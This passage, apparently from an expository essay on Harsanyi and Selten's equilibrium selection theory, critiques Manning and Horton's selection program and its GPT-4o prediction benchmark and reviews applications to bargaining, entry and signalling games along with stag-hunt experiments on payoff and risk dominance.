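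| | Other plays D | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the uniformly perturbed game, A is always better than D, and the strict equilibria are "both play A", "both play B" and "both play C". Some are barely strict, because A is better than B by only 2ε against a player who intends A, and B is better than C by only 2ε against a player who intends B. The next table compares the deviation losses for each pair of candidates.

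| Pair | Loss at the first | Loss at the second | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2ε | about 2 | B |
| B and C | 2ε | about 1 | C |
| A and C | about 3 | about 1 | A |

B risk-dominates A, C risk-dominates B, and A risk-dominates C, so risk dominance eliminates none of the three. Against an even mixture of the three, B yields 5/3 on average, while A and C each yield 1. Both players therefore start with B. Since both playing B is a strict equilibrium, the tracing path stays there, and "both play B" replaces the group.

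The circle matters only in a theory that doesn't use payoff comparisons, such as Harsanyi's later one. The 1988 theory selects "both play A" because its payoff of 3 is higher than those of the other two candidates. Three other procedures each give a different result in this game. The payoff filter as Manning and Horton print it, applied to the original game, keeps "both play D", worth 4. The 1988 theory without payoff dominance selects "both play B", worth 2, and repeated elimination leaves "both play C", worth 1.

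Van Damme objects that an even mixture ignores the size of the advantage in each comparison. C has an overwhelming advantage over B, as B does over A, but A has only a moderate advantage over C. Players who took this into account might consider C more likely than the others, and C is the best reply once its probability is more than three times A's.

In 1989, Werner Güth and Bernd Kalkofen proposed a repair that measures this strength. A player's resistance at one equilibrium against another is the highest probability of the others switching to the second equilibrium at which the player still prefers to stay with the first. At "both play A", a player stays until the probability that the other switches to C reaches 3/4. At "both play C", a player stays only until the probability that the other switches to A reaches 1/4. The ratio of 3/4 to 1/4 is 3 for each player, and multiplying the two players'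 ratios gives A a resistance of 9 against C.

Güth and Kalkofen then find the strongest resistance against each equilibrium and select the equilibrium for which it is weakest. As ε goes to zero, B's resistance against A grows without limit, and so does C's against B. The strongest resistance against C is A's, which stays near 9. The rule therefore selects C, the action that also survives repeated elimination. Van Damme reports that the rule selects A, but his definitions and payoffs give C, so he seems to have swapped the values for A and C.

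This rule cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each equilibrium its own list of resistances and ranks the lists. But it can select a different equilibrium from the one left by repeated elimination. In van Damme's other four-action game, only A and C are candidates, and the rule selects A while elimination leaves C.

The repair is also incomplete. Van Damme notes in his later survey that the players' resistances can be combined in different ways, and that the solution may depend on the choice. Selten's 1995 axioms single out one way, but only for a restricted class of games with two strict equilibria, so they don't cover circles, which need at least three. Harsanyi's 1995 method avoids circles by comparing all equilibria at once instead of in pairs.

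### What Manning and Horton counted

Manning and Horton drew their 1,500 games from a family of about 883,000. In every game, two players each pick a whole number from a range containing 6 to 21 numbers. They earn points that usually rise with the number they pick, plus a bonus of 1 to 20 points if the two numbers meet some condition. The eleven possible conditions include the numbers being equal, their sum being odd, and one player's number being a certain amount below the other's.

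Their program selected an equilibrium in 1,487 games. They report the following counts.

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| One symmetric equilibrium, so no selection among symmetric equilibria | 467 |
| Several symmetric equilibria | 1,020 |
| Selected equilibrium described as payoff-dominant | 328 |
| Selected equilibrium described as risk-dominant | 1,026 |
| Selected equilibrium is pure | 875 |
| Selected equilibrium is mixed | 612 |

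The counts of payoff-dominant and risk-dominant selections don't show how often each step decided. They add up to 1,354, so some games must belong to both groups. Manning and Horton present both as counts of games with several symmetric equilibria, but the risk-dominant count is 1,026 and there are only 1,020 such games. Either at least six of the risk-dominant selections come from other games, or one of the figures is wrong.

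In one game from the family, each player picks a number from 1 to 6 and earns that many points, and both earn 20 more if they pick the same number. If both pick 6, each gets 26, the highest payoff in any equilibrium, so "both pick 6" is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant. For example, a player who switches alone from "both pick 6" to 5 loses 21, while a player who switches alone from "both pick 5" to 6 loses 19. A count of how often the selected equilibrium has each property therefore includes this game under both, although in the 1988 theory the payoff comparison would decide it.

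A game with only one symmetric equilibrium can still have several equilibria to select from. In another game from the family, each player again picks a number from 1 to 6 and earns that amount, and both earn 10 more if the sum is odd. Picking 2 or 4 is always worse than picking 6, and picking 1 or 3 is always worse than picking 5. That leaves a two-action game with the following payoffs for each player.

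| | Other picks 5 | Other picks 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 | 6 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one player picks 5 and the other picks 6. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player picks 6 with probability 11/20 and has an expected payoff of 10.5. Manning and Horton would count this as a game that didn't need the selection procedure. But the two pure equilibria are mirror images, each with a product of 9 × 11 = 99, so the 1988 theory can reach the mixed equilibrium only by tracing from their centroid. Both procedures select the same equilibrium, but someone counting the deciding steps would record "none" for Manning and Horton's procedure and "tracing" for the 1988 theory.

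Many games in the sample are like this, including nearly all those that reward an odd sum or picking different numbers. Manning and Horton drew each of these two conditions with a probability of about 0.086, which implies about 258 games in total. The pattern holds whenever the bonus is at least 3 points, as it is in nine games in ten. The 1988 theory would therefore need its last tie-break in roughly 230 of the 1,500 games, or about 15%, even though Manning and Horton report that their program barely uses tracing.

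### Symmetry, the program and the sample

Part of Manning and Horton's finding follows from symmetry alone, because symmetric equilibria can be ranked by payoff unless their payoffs tie. In the game that pays 20 for picking the same number, each of the 63 possible sets of numbers supports exactly one equilibrium, in which both players mix over that set. All 63 are symmetric, and comparing their payoffs is enough to select "both pick 6", so a long list of equilibria doesn't make the selection difficult.

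The program's design explains why tracing is so rare. The program traces only if the winning component contains several equilibria or has no symmetric one. If the payoff filter never lets an asymmetric component eliminate a symmetric one, at least one symmetric component always reaches the risk index. With a complete list of equilibria and no ties in the payoffs, the program can then never reach the tracing stage. Tracing would then be equally rare in any sample of such games, because of how Manning and Horton wrote the program.

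Their remark that the fourth stage is barely used also suggests which payoff filter the program applies. The printed rule, which has no safeguard, would delete the mixed equilibrium in each of the roughly 230 games with mirror-image equilibria, and the program would have to trace in all of them. That hardly fits "barely used", so the program probably protects symmetric equilibria in some way.

It is less clear how far the protection goes. If only another symmetric component could delete a symmetric one, the program would nearly always select the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff. One might then expect far more than 328 payoff-dominant selections among 1,020 games. There are at least two possible explanations:

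- Manning and Horton may require a payoff-dominant equilibrium to be better for both players than every asymmetric equilibrium too. Suppose the players pick numbers from 1 to 7, earn those numbers, and both get 10 more if the sum is below 7. "Both pick 3" gives each player 13, the most that any symmetric equilibrium offers. But picking 2 and 4 is also an equilibrium and gives the players 12 and 14, so "both pick 3" is not better for both.
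- The filter may never delete a symmetric component, which would leave the choice to the risk index and, among pure equilibria, to the order of the list.

If the first explanation is right, payoffs decide most of the selections, and the label understates their role. If the second is right, many of the selections described as risk-dominant depend on list order.

How often each step decides also depends on the sample of games. In seven of the eleven conditions, both players get the bonus or neither does, and no separate gap between the numbers has to be set. Because of a mistake in removing duplicate games, these conditions make up about 60% of the sample, compared with about 30% if every distinct game had been equally likely. Manning and Horton checked that the mistake has little effect on their comparison of predictions, but that check does not show whether the mistake affects how often each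 step decides.

Two of the conditions require the sum of the numbers to equal or stay below the upper end of the range. In about 40% of the games with these conditions, the range starts so high that even the lowest possible sum exceeds its upper end. No pair of numbers can then meet the requirement, so the only sensible choice for everyone is the highest number.

The game that inspired the family is at the other extreme. Players ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and earn 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other. The game has no pure equilibrium. In its only symmetric equilibrium, players ask for 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%, and expect to earn 20 from each of these requests. Selecting an equilibrium here also requires no ranking by payoff or risk.

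To measure how much each step matters, Manning and Horton would need to record how many equilibria remain after it and how often omitting it changes the final selection. The second measure is important because a step can remove many equilibria that a later step would have removed anyway.

### Which step decides in bargaining

The main applications of the 1988 theory are to games in which players want different things, where the payoff comparison rarely decides. Harsanyi and Selten modelled many bargaining problems as unanimity games, in which everyone gets zero unless all players choose the same agreement. The theory selects the agreement with the largest product of payoffs, provided no other agreement ties with it.

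For two players this is the product rule, because each player's deviation loss is the whole payoff. With more players, the result follows from the prior for a risk comparison. Suppose agreement A gives player i a payoff of aᵢ and agreement B gives bᵢ. Under the prior, player j chooses A with probability aⱼ/(aⱼ + bⱼ) and B with probability bⱼ/(aⱼ + bⱼ). Player i's expected payoff from A is aᵢ times the probability that all the others choose A, and similarly for B. The denominators are the same in both cases, so player i prefers A if

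a₁a₂…aₙ > b₁b₂…bₙ.

Every player faces this same inequality, so they all start with the same agreement, and the tracing procedure leaves them there. An agreement that is better for everyone also has the larger product, so the selection here is the same whether payoff dominance or risk dominance comes first.

An outside option makes tracing do more of the work. Suppose two players bargain over a dollar and player 1 can take a sure amount α instead. Van Damme reports that the theory gives player 1

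max(√α, 1/2)

and player 2 the rest. The option therefore has no effect until α exceeds 1/4. If α is 0.36, player 1 gets 0.60.

The square root arises if player 1 must either take α or name a division at the same moment as player 2 names one. Suppose α = 0.36 and we compare the division that gives player 1 0.60 with the equal division. Player 1 assigns probability z to player 2 naming the 0.60 division. Player 1 names that division too if z is above 0.6, names the equal division if z is below 0.28, and otherwise takes the sure 0.36. The prior therefore gives these choices probabilities of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.32.

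Player 2 expects 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 from naming the division that favours player 1, and 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.14 from naming the equal division. Player 2 therefore starts with the first, which gives player 2 a smaller share but which player 1 is less likely to reject. Player 1 starts by taking the outside option, but becomes more confident as t rises that player 2 will concede 0.60, and switches to the division that favours player 1 at t = 0.28. That division therefore risk-dominates the equal one, although the product of its payoffs is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the equal division.

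More generally, when player 2 compares two nearby divisions in this range, the better one has the larger value of

(1 − x)(1 − α/x),

where x is player 1's share. This is largest at x = √α. If α is below 1/4, naming one of two nearly equal divisions always promises player 1 more than α, so the option drops out of the prior and the equal division wins.

The order of moves also matters. If player 1 had to decide about the outside option before the bargaining, the two players would then form a cell, and the theory would select the equal division, so player 1 would take the option only if α exceeded 1/2.

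Competition can change the division in a similar way. If a seller owns an object worth nothing to the seller and 1 to each possible buyer, the theory selects a price of 1/2 with one buyer and 3/5 with two.

### Which step decides in entry and signalling games

Selten and Güth applied the theory in 1982 to firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each entrant's revenue falls as more firms enter, and the firms have different entry costs. The theory selects entry by the firms with the lowest costs, until another entrant would lose money.

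With two firms, risk dominance explains why. Suppose a firm that enters earns 10 alone or 4 if both enter, before paying an entry cost of 5 for firm 1 or 6 for firm 2. Each firm profits from entering only if the other stays out, so there are two pure equilibria, each with one entrant. In the equilibrium where only firm 1 enters, firm 1 would lose 5 by staying out and firm 2 would lose 2 by entering, so the product of these losses is 10. In the other equilibrium, firm 2 would lose 4 by staying out and firm 1 would lose 1 by entering, so the product is 4. The theory selects the equilibrium with the larger product, in which only firm 1 enters. If both firms had entry costs of 5, the products would tie, and the tracing procedure would lead each firm to enter with probability 5/6 and expect zero profit.

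In education games based on Spence's model, the search for candidates can be enough to select an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in the Spence Signaling Game* (van Damme and Güth, 1991) studies a version with one productive and one unproductive type of worker. When unproductive workers are rare, there is only one primitive formation, and it contains the best equilibrium in which neither type signals. When they are more common, an equilibrium in which only productive workers signal also belongs to a primitive formation, and it risk-dominates the one without signaling. The procedure always selects the equilibrium that productive workers prefer.

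The simple signalling games that Mitzkewitz solved divide in a similar way. After splitting and reduction, he distinguishes eight cases, leaving aside those with accidental ties.

| What decides | Cases |
|---|---|
| The perturbed game has only one equilibrium | 4 |
| Several equilibria, but only one primitive formation | 2 |
| Risk dominance between two strict equilibria | 2 |
| Payoff dominance | 0 |
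| Tracing from the centroid of tied candidates | 0 |

In the two cases that reach a comparison, the two types of sender prefer different equilibria, so neither equilibrium is better for everyone. These games don't need the tracing procedure as a tie-break, but they sometimes need it to decide the risk comparison, when the best replies to the prior don't form an equilibrium. The table counts kinds of games, not how often they occur, and the eight cases may not be equally common.

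Payoff dominance decides some of the games that Mitzkewitz simplifies by first fixing one type of sender. But across these applications, much of the selection depends on perturbation, formations and risk comparisons, which the four-stage version omits or replaces.

### Why the solution can jump

A strict equilibrium usually remains one when payoffs change slightly. As long as the theory keeps selecting it, the players' strategies stay the same. When the theory switches to another strict equilibrium, their strategies change all at once, even if payoffs change only slightly.

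The effect is easiest to see when priority shifts from payoffs to risk. In the next game, player 2 receives 2 + d if both players play risky, where d is close to zero.

| | Player 2 plays risky | Player 2 plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays risky | 4, 2 + d | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays safe | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If d is 0.01, "both play risky" is better for both players and the theory selects it. If d is −0.01, player 2 slightly prefers "both play safe", so payoff dominance no longer applies. The product of the deviation losses is 0.99 for "both play risky" and 4 for "both play safe", so risk dominance selects "both play safe". Player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 2 because player 2's payoff in one outcome fell by 0.02. Risk dominance also favours "both play safe" when d is 0.01, but the theory does not use it there because payoff dominance applies.

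Because of the tie-break, a small change in cost can make the outcome of the entry game jump. If both firms have costs of 5, each enters with probability 5/6. If firm 1's cost falls to 4.99, firm 1 enters for certain, firm 2 stays out, and firm 1's expected profit rises from zero to 5.01.

The candidate list can change too. Suppose a productive worker is worth 1 to competing employers and an unproductive worker is worth nothing, and that education costs a productive worker 0.3 but is too expensive for an unproductive one to imitate. If 29% of workers are unproductive, nobody gets educated and everyone earns the average value of 0.71. If 31% are unproductive, productive workers signal their value by getting educated and keep 0.7 after paying for it, more than the average of 0.69. Their net pay barely changes, but the wage of unproductive workers drops from about 0.7 to zero. Van Damme traces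 this jump in the Spence model to the point where the signalling equilibrium enters the comparison.

Jumps can even occur within a single risk comparison. In one of Mitzkewitz's cases, both a sender type and the receiver want to abandon their initial plans as t rises. If the sender type switches first, the path reaches one equilibrium immediately, but if the receiver does, the other sender type also switches and the path ends at the other equilibrium. A small change in payoffs can reverse the order in which they switch and so change the solution.

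Some jumps have a sensible interpretation. In one of Harsanyi and Selten's bargaining games, two players divide 100, and player 2 may privately have a fallback worth a positive amount. If the fallback is worth less than about 81, both types of player 2 propose the same division as player 1. If it is worth more, the type with the fallback proposes to give player 1 nothing, and bargaining with that type fails. A strong enough fallback can reasonably cause a breakdown, even though an agreement could still have made both players better off.

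Some of the theory's selections are harder to defend. Güth and Selten studied the sale of an artwork that may be a forgery, where only the seller knows whether it is genuine. Depending on the payoffs and the probability of a forgery, the theory selects no sale, a price equal to the buyer's full expected value, or a compromise in which the buyer bears more of the risk than the seller. The price jumps at some parameter values, and Güth and Selten admitted that they had no plausible intuitive explanation for these jumps.

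## Whether people play the selected equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten wrote their theory for ideally rational players who know that the others are equally rational. If people in a laboratory don't play the equilibrium it selects, the theory's advice could still be right for ideally rational players. But economists also use selected equilibria to predict behaviour, and experiments can test those predictions.

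Experiments also matter to a rational player playing with ordinary people. In the stag hunt, the 1988 theory recommends the risky action, which is better only if the other player takes it with probability above 2/3. If only half of people take it, the risky action earns 2 on average and the safe action earns 2.5.

The selection is hard to test by itself. People may depart from the selected equilibrium because they expect a different one, are not playing an equilibrium at all, or care about more than their own earnings. Games with two actions and two strict equilibria give the clearest evidence, since each action belongs to one of the equilibria. The theory excludes learning from past play, so people's first choices are more relevant than their later choices.

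### Manning and Horton's test

Manning and Horton recruited 4,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and kept 4,249 of them after attention and validity checks. Each person made one choice in one game against a stranger, and about three people played each game. Everyone received $0.50, and a random 1% also received a dollar per point, so a point was worth one cent on average.

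Manning and Horton compared four ways of predicting these choices:

- The equilibrium that their program selected.
- AI agents, which were copies of the language model GPT-4o with instructions to reason at different levels of strategic depth. Manning and Horton had chosen the mix of instructions to match people's choices in the older game of asking for 11 to 20.
- The cognitive hierarchy model, in which the lowest level of players choose at random and each higher level chooses a best reply to the mix of levels below it. Earlier experiments suggested the share of players at each level, with about 22% at the lowest.
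- Uniform guessing, which gives every available number the same probability.

Each method's score was the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the choices people made. By this measure, the AI agents gave those choices 1.38 times the probability that the selected equilibria did, 1.48 times that of the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.22 times that of uniform guessing.

By these ratios, the selected equilibria gave the actual choices about 7% more probability than the cognitive hierarchy model did (1.48/1.38), and about 12% less than uniform guessing, which gives every available number the same probability (1.22/1.38). Given the standard errors, chance could explain the first difference but is unlikely to explain the second.

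### How much random play to assume

A pure equilibrium gives zero probability to every action except the one it predicts, so a single unexpected choice would make its average score infinitely bad. Manning and Horton therefore assumed that people follow the prediction 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They did the same for the AI agents, but not for the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players. They repeated the analysis with other amounts of random play. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how many times as much probability the selected equilibria gave to people's choices as each alternative did.

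| Assumed random play | Compared with cognitive hierarchy | Compared with uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 1.28 | 1.05 |

The ranking depends on the assumption. At 10%, the selected equilibria do worse than both alternatives, and at 30% they do better than both.

This is because confident errors lower the score sharply. Suppose a game has 13 available numbers and the selected equilibrium is pure. If 20% of play is random, the equilibrium number gets a probability of about 0.815 and every other number gets about 0.015, while uniform guessing gives each number 0.077. A correct prediction therefore gives the chosen number about 10.6 times the probability that uniform guessing does, and a wrong one gives it a fifth. The equilibrium has to be right about 41% of the time to score better than uniform guessing.

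In the experiment, 30.4% of people chose the action that the selected equilibrium made most likely. Someone choosing at random would pick a particular action less than 9% of the time in games of these sizes. The selected equilibria did best of the four methods on this measure, ahead of the cognitive hierarchy model (28.5%) and the AI agents (24.3%), but they scored badly because they gave the most likely action too high a probability.

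An allowance of 20% for random play was probably too small. About 54% of people chose an action that had zero probability in the selected equilibrium, and 20% random play can explain at most 20 of those percentage points. Manning and Horton based the 20% on estimates of 20% to 30% from other experiments. In their own data, the selected equilibria would score higher than uniform guessing with any allowance from 30% up to just under 100%, because the average log score is a concave function of the allowance.

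The selected equilibria also predicted people's choices better when more was at stake. Manning and Horton's regressions imply that, when the bonus was 1 point, the equilibria with 20% random play gave those choices roughly three quarters of the probability that uniform guessing did. When the bonus was 20 points, the two probabilities were about equal.

### What the test says about selection

Manning and Horton compared the selected equilibrium with methods that don't require equilibrium play. A poor score could therefore mean either that people don't play an equilibrium or that the program selects the wrong one. Comparing the selected equilibrium with other equilibria of the same games would test the selection more directly. Separate results for the 467 games with only one symmetric equilibrium would also help, because the program has no choice among symmetric equilibria there.

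In the remaining games, flaws in the program could lower the score. For example, in the game that pays 20 more for picking the same number from 1 to 6, the 1988 theory selects "both pick 6", but the program might select "both pick 1" only because it comes first in the list. Every choice of 6 would then count as evidence against the benchmark, even though it matches the 1988 theory. Manning and Horton's result is therefore evidence about their four-stage version, and only indirectly about the 1988 theory.

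### A game where payoff and risk agree

In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, Keser and Vogt (2000) tested a game in which Harsanyi and Selten's two criteria select the same equilibrium. The table gives a player's own payoffs in Deutsche Marks.

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 20 |
| Y | 5 | 70 |

The equilibrium in which both players choose Y pays more than the one in which both choose X, and its deviation loss is 50, compared with 45. The 1988 theory therefore selects Y whichever criterion it applies first. At the University of Karlsruhe, 48 people played the game once, anonymously and without talking, and one pair in six received the money. Only 28 people, or 58%, chose Y.

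Keser and Vogt show that occasional mistakes cannot explain this result. Even if everyone intended to play Y and a quarter chose X by mistake, a result this far from the prediction would occur less than 1% of the time. But the sample is small, so the share choosing Y in a larger group could plausibly be between 44% and 72%.

The theory predicts that players will choose Y, but only 58% did. Y was still the better choice on average, earning 42.9 against a randomly chosen participant, compared with 32.5 for X. A player would prefer Y if they thought the other would choose it with probability above 0.47.

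Keser and Vogt explain the choices of X by modified risk dominance, a criterion from Bodo Vogt and Wulf Albers. It assumes that people perceive amounts of money in steps between easily accessible numbers, such as 10, 20, 50 and 100. In this game, 20 counts as one step above zero, 50 as two and 100 as three. The number 70 comes halfway between two and three steps, at 2.5, and below 20 the scale is proportional, so 5 is a quarter of a step. The criterion then compares deviation losses in steps:

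- At "both play X", the loss is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.
- At "both play Y", the loss is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

"Both play X" now has the larger loss and is less risky. The difference between 5 and 20 feels larger than the difference between 50 and 70.

This explains why X is attractive, but not why most people chose Y. Modified risk dominance selects X for everyone, so it predicts the choice that only a minority made. "Both play Y" still has the higher payoffs after the conversion into steps, so the 1988 theory would select it either way. The explanation works only if payoff dominance has no priority.

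Ordinary risk aversion would affect the comparison in the same way. If people's utility is the square root of the money they receive, the deviation losses are about 4.8 for "both play X" and 3.9 for "both play Y". An experiment that pays in money therefore also tests the assumption that people value each additional mark equally.

Keser and Vogt consider two further explanations. The first is that cautious players might choose X because its worst payoff is 20, while Y's is 5. But other experiments found that people also respond strongly to payoffs other than the worst one. The second is that people might be playing the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses X with probability 0.526. The observed share of 42% is fairly close to that, but it is unclear why people would aim for an equilibrium that pays each player about 36, less than either pure equilibrium.

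### Stag hunts and the size of deviation losses

When payoff and risk favour different equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects the one with the higher payoffs. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) describes the first laboratory test of this conflict in the stag hunt, by Russell Cooper and co-authors in 1992. In that game, a player should take the risky action only if the probability that the other player takes it is above 0.8. Thirty people played 22 rounds with changing partners, and the overwhelming majority of choices were safe.

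Risk dominance does not always determine behaviour, although this result helped create the impression that it does. Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight experiments, including Cooper's, with 970 people. They sorted the games into 14 combinations of deviation losses, measured relative to the gain from moving from the safe equilibrium to the risky one. In 11 combinations, most people took the risky action in the first round, although safe play was risk-dominant in most of the games. In games with the same relative losses as Cooper's, 41% of people took the risky action in the first round and 13% in the eighth.

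Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment. In its main version, 70 people played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. Each player always earned 90 points if both took the risky action and 60 if both took the safe one, so the 1988 theory selects the risky action in all 16 games. The games differed only in what players earned when their actions didn't match, which determines the deviation losses. The table shows the percentage of people who took the risky action in the first and last rounds.

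| Loss from deviating when both play risky | Safe loss 20 | Safe loss 30 | Safe loss 40 | Safe loss 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 → 50 | 51 → 21 | 39 → 11 | 40 → 9 |
| 25 | 73 → 84 | 56 → 36 | 47 → 20 | 44 → 10 |
| 45 | 84 → 96 | 74 → 80 | 59 → 40 | 43 → 19 |
| 65 | 84 → 97 | 81 → 96 | 73 → 91 | 63 → 57 |

The "safe loss" is what a player loses by deviating when both play safe. Risky play is risk-dominant when the loss on the left is larger than the safe loss, as it is in eight of the games.

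People responded to the size of the losses, and more strongly with experience, but they did not switch all at once at the point where risk dominance changes. With losses of 45 and 40, risky play was risk-dominant, but only 40% chose it in the last round. Half chose it with losses of 5 and 20, even though risky play was not risk-dominant there.

In the first round, 61% of choices were the risky option, which payoff dominance predicts, and 63% were the option that risk dominance predicts. By the last round, payoff dominance predicted 51% of choices and risk dominance 79%. Risk dominance was much better at predicting the choices of experienced players, but hardly better at predicting first choices, which the theory is about. These percentages depend on the mix of games, and even in the first round people knew that more rounds would follow.

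Dal Bó and colleagues also tested whether risk aversion was responsible. In a second version, points were percentage chances of winning $35. With only one prize, anyone who maximizes expected utility wants the highest chance of winning, however cautious they are about money. By the last round, behavior did not differ significantly from the main version in any of the 16 games. This counts against risk aversion as a general explanation, but it doesn't exclude modified risk dominance, because people could also perceive equal increases in percentage points as unequal.

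### Separating the two criteria

Changing a payoff in a stag hunt often changes both the risk and the benefit of coordinating. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, separated the two by varying players' own incentives independently of how much one player's choice helps the other. As in the earlier stag hunt with a bonus, the payoff comparison can change while best replies stay the same. Participants made their choices from lists and received no feedback, which kept their decisions close to those in a one-shot game.

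Payoff dominance and risk dominance each had a significant effect of its own. This is evidence against using a theory with only one of these criteria, including Harsanyi's later theory, to describe behaviour. It is also evidence against giving payoff dominance absolute priority, because risk dominance would then have no effect when one equilibrium is better for both players.

Jagau also asked people what they expected others to do. Differences in these beliefs explained the reactions to risk dominance and most of the reactions to payoff dominance. Most people who were drawn to the better-paying equilibrium seem to have expected others to be drawn to it too. Harsanyi and Selten thought payoff dominance would work this way, except that their players all have the same expectations. Concern for others, or a tendency to assume that others think as they do, played at most a minor role.

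In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) proposes a criterion that weighs how noticeable the risky action's high payoff is against how noticeable its risk is, and that allows for individual differences. In data from ten experiments, it predicted individual choices better than the other selection criteria he considered. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) measures how strongly each person responds to the attractiveness of the risky action, using seven stag hunts with changing partners and no feedback. In both papers, people respond to risk to different degrees, whereas the 1988 theory gives everyone the same recommendation.

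### Repetition, group size and communication

Repetition can lead similar groups to opposite outcomes. In the game with losses of 65 and 50, one session run by Dal Bó and colleagues reached more than 90% risky play, while another fell below 20%. Since the rules were the same, the difference must come from the people and their early experiences, as in Nash's "mass action" interpretation. In the older experiments, risky play tended to be more common when the same two people could expect to meet more often, at least in the games with Cooper's threshold of 0.8.

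Group size matters because one cautious person can lower everyone's payoff, as in the stag hunt with many players. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied this with a minimum-effort game, in which each person chooses an effort level and the lowest choice in the group limits what everyone earns. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose the highest effort, but play in larger groups quickly settled on the lowest. Pairs often reached a good outcome, while groups of seven or more did not.

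Payoff dominance selects the highest effort for any group size, so it cannot explain this effect. The 1988 theory's risk comparison does depend on group size, but payoff dominance overrides it here.

Communication can help, but how much depends on the payoffs. In the Manchester experiment by Clark and colleagues, announcements made risky play far more common when the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did. They increased it much less when each player wanted the other to play risky regardless of their own choice.

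People also respond to details that the 1988 theory ignores. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave people one stag hunt at a time instead of 16, they chose the risky action more often, even though the theory would solve each of the 16 games separately. Adding three more actions to the single game made little difference, so the number of options doesn't seem to be the reason. Berninghaus, Todorova and Vogt found that people chose the risk-dominant action more often if they had first described their attitude to risk (*How Sensitive is Strategy Selection in Coordination Games?*). Rydval and Ortmann found that the possibility of losing money moved play slightly towards the better-paying equilibrium.

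Random signals can have a similar effect. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer showed people signals unrelated to the payoffs, and a conspicuous public signal was enough for them to start coordinating on it. Signals that were more closely correlated between players moved play further from the risk-dominant equilibrium. The 1988 theory rules out this kind of coordination, just as it rules out coordination by the couple who watch a coin toss before playing the battle of the sexes.
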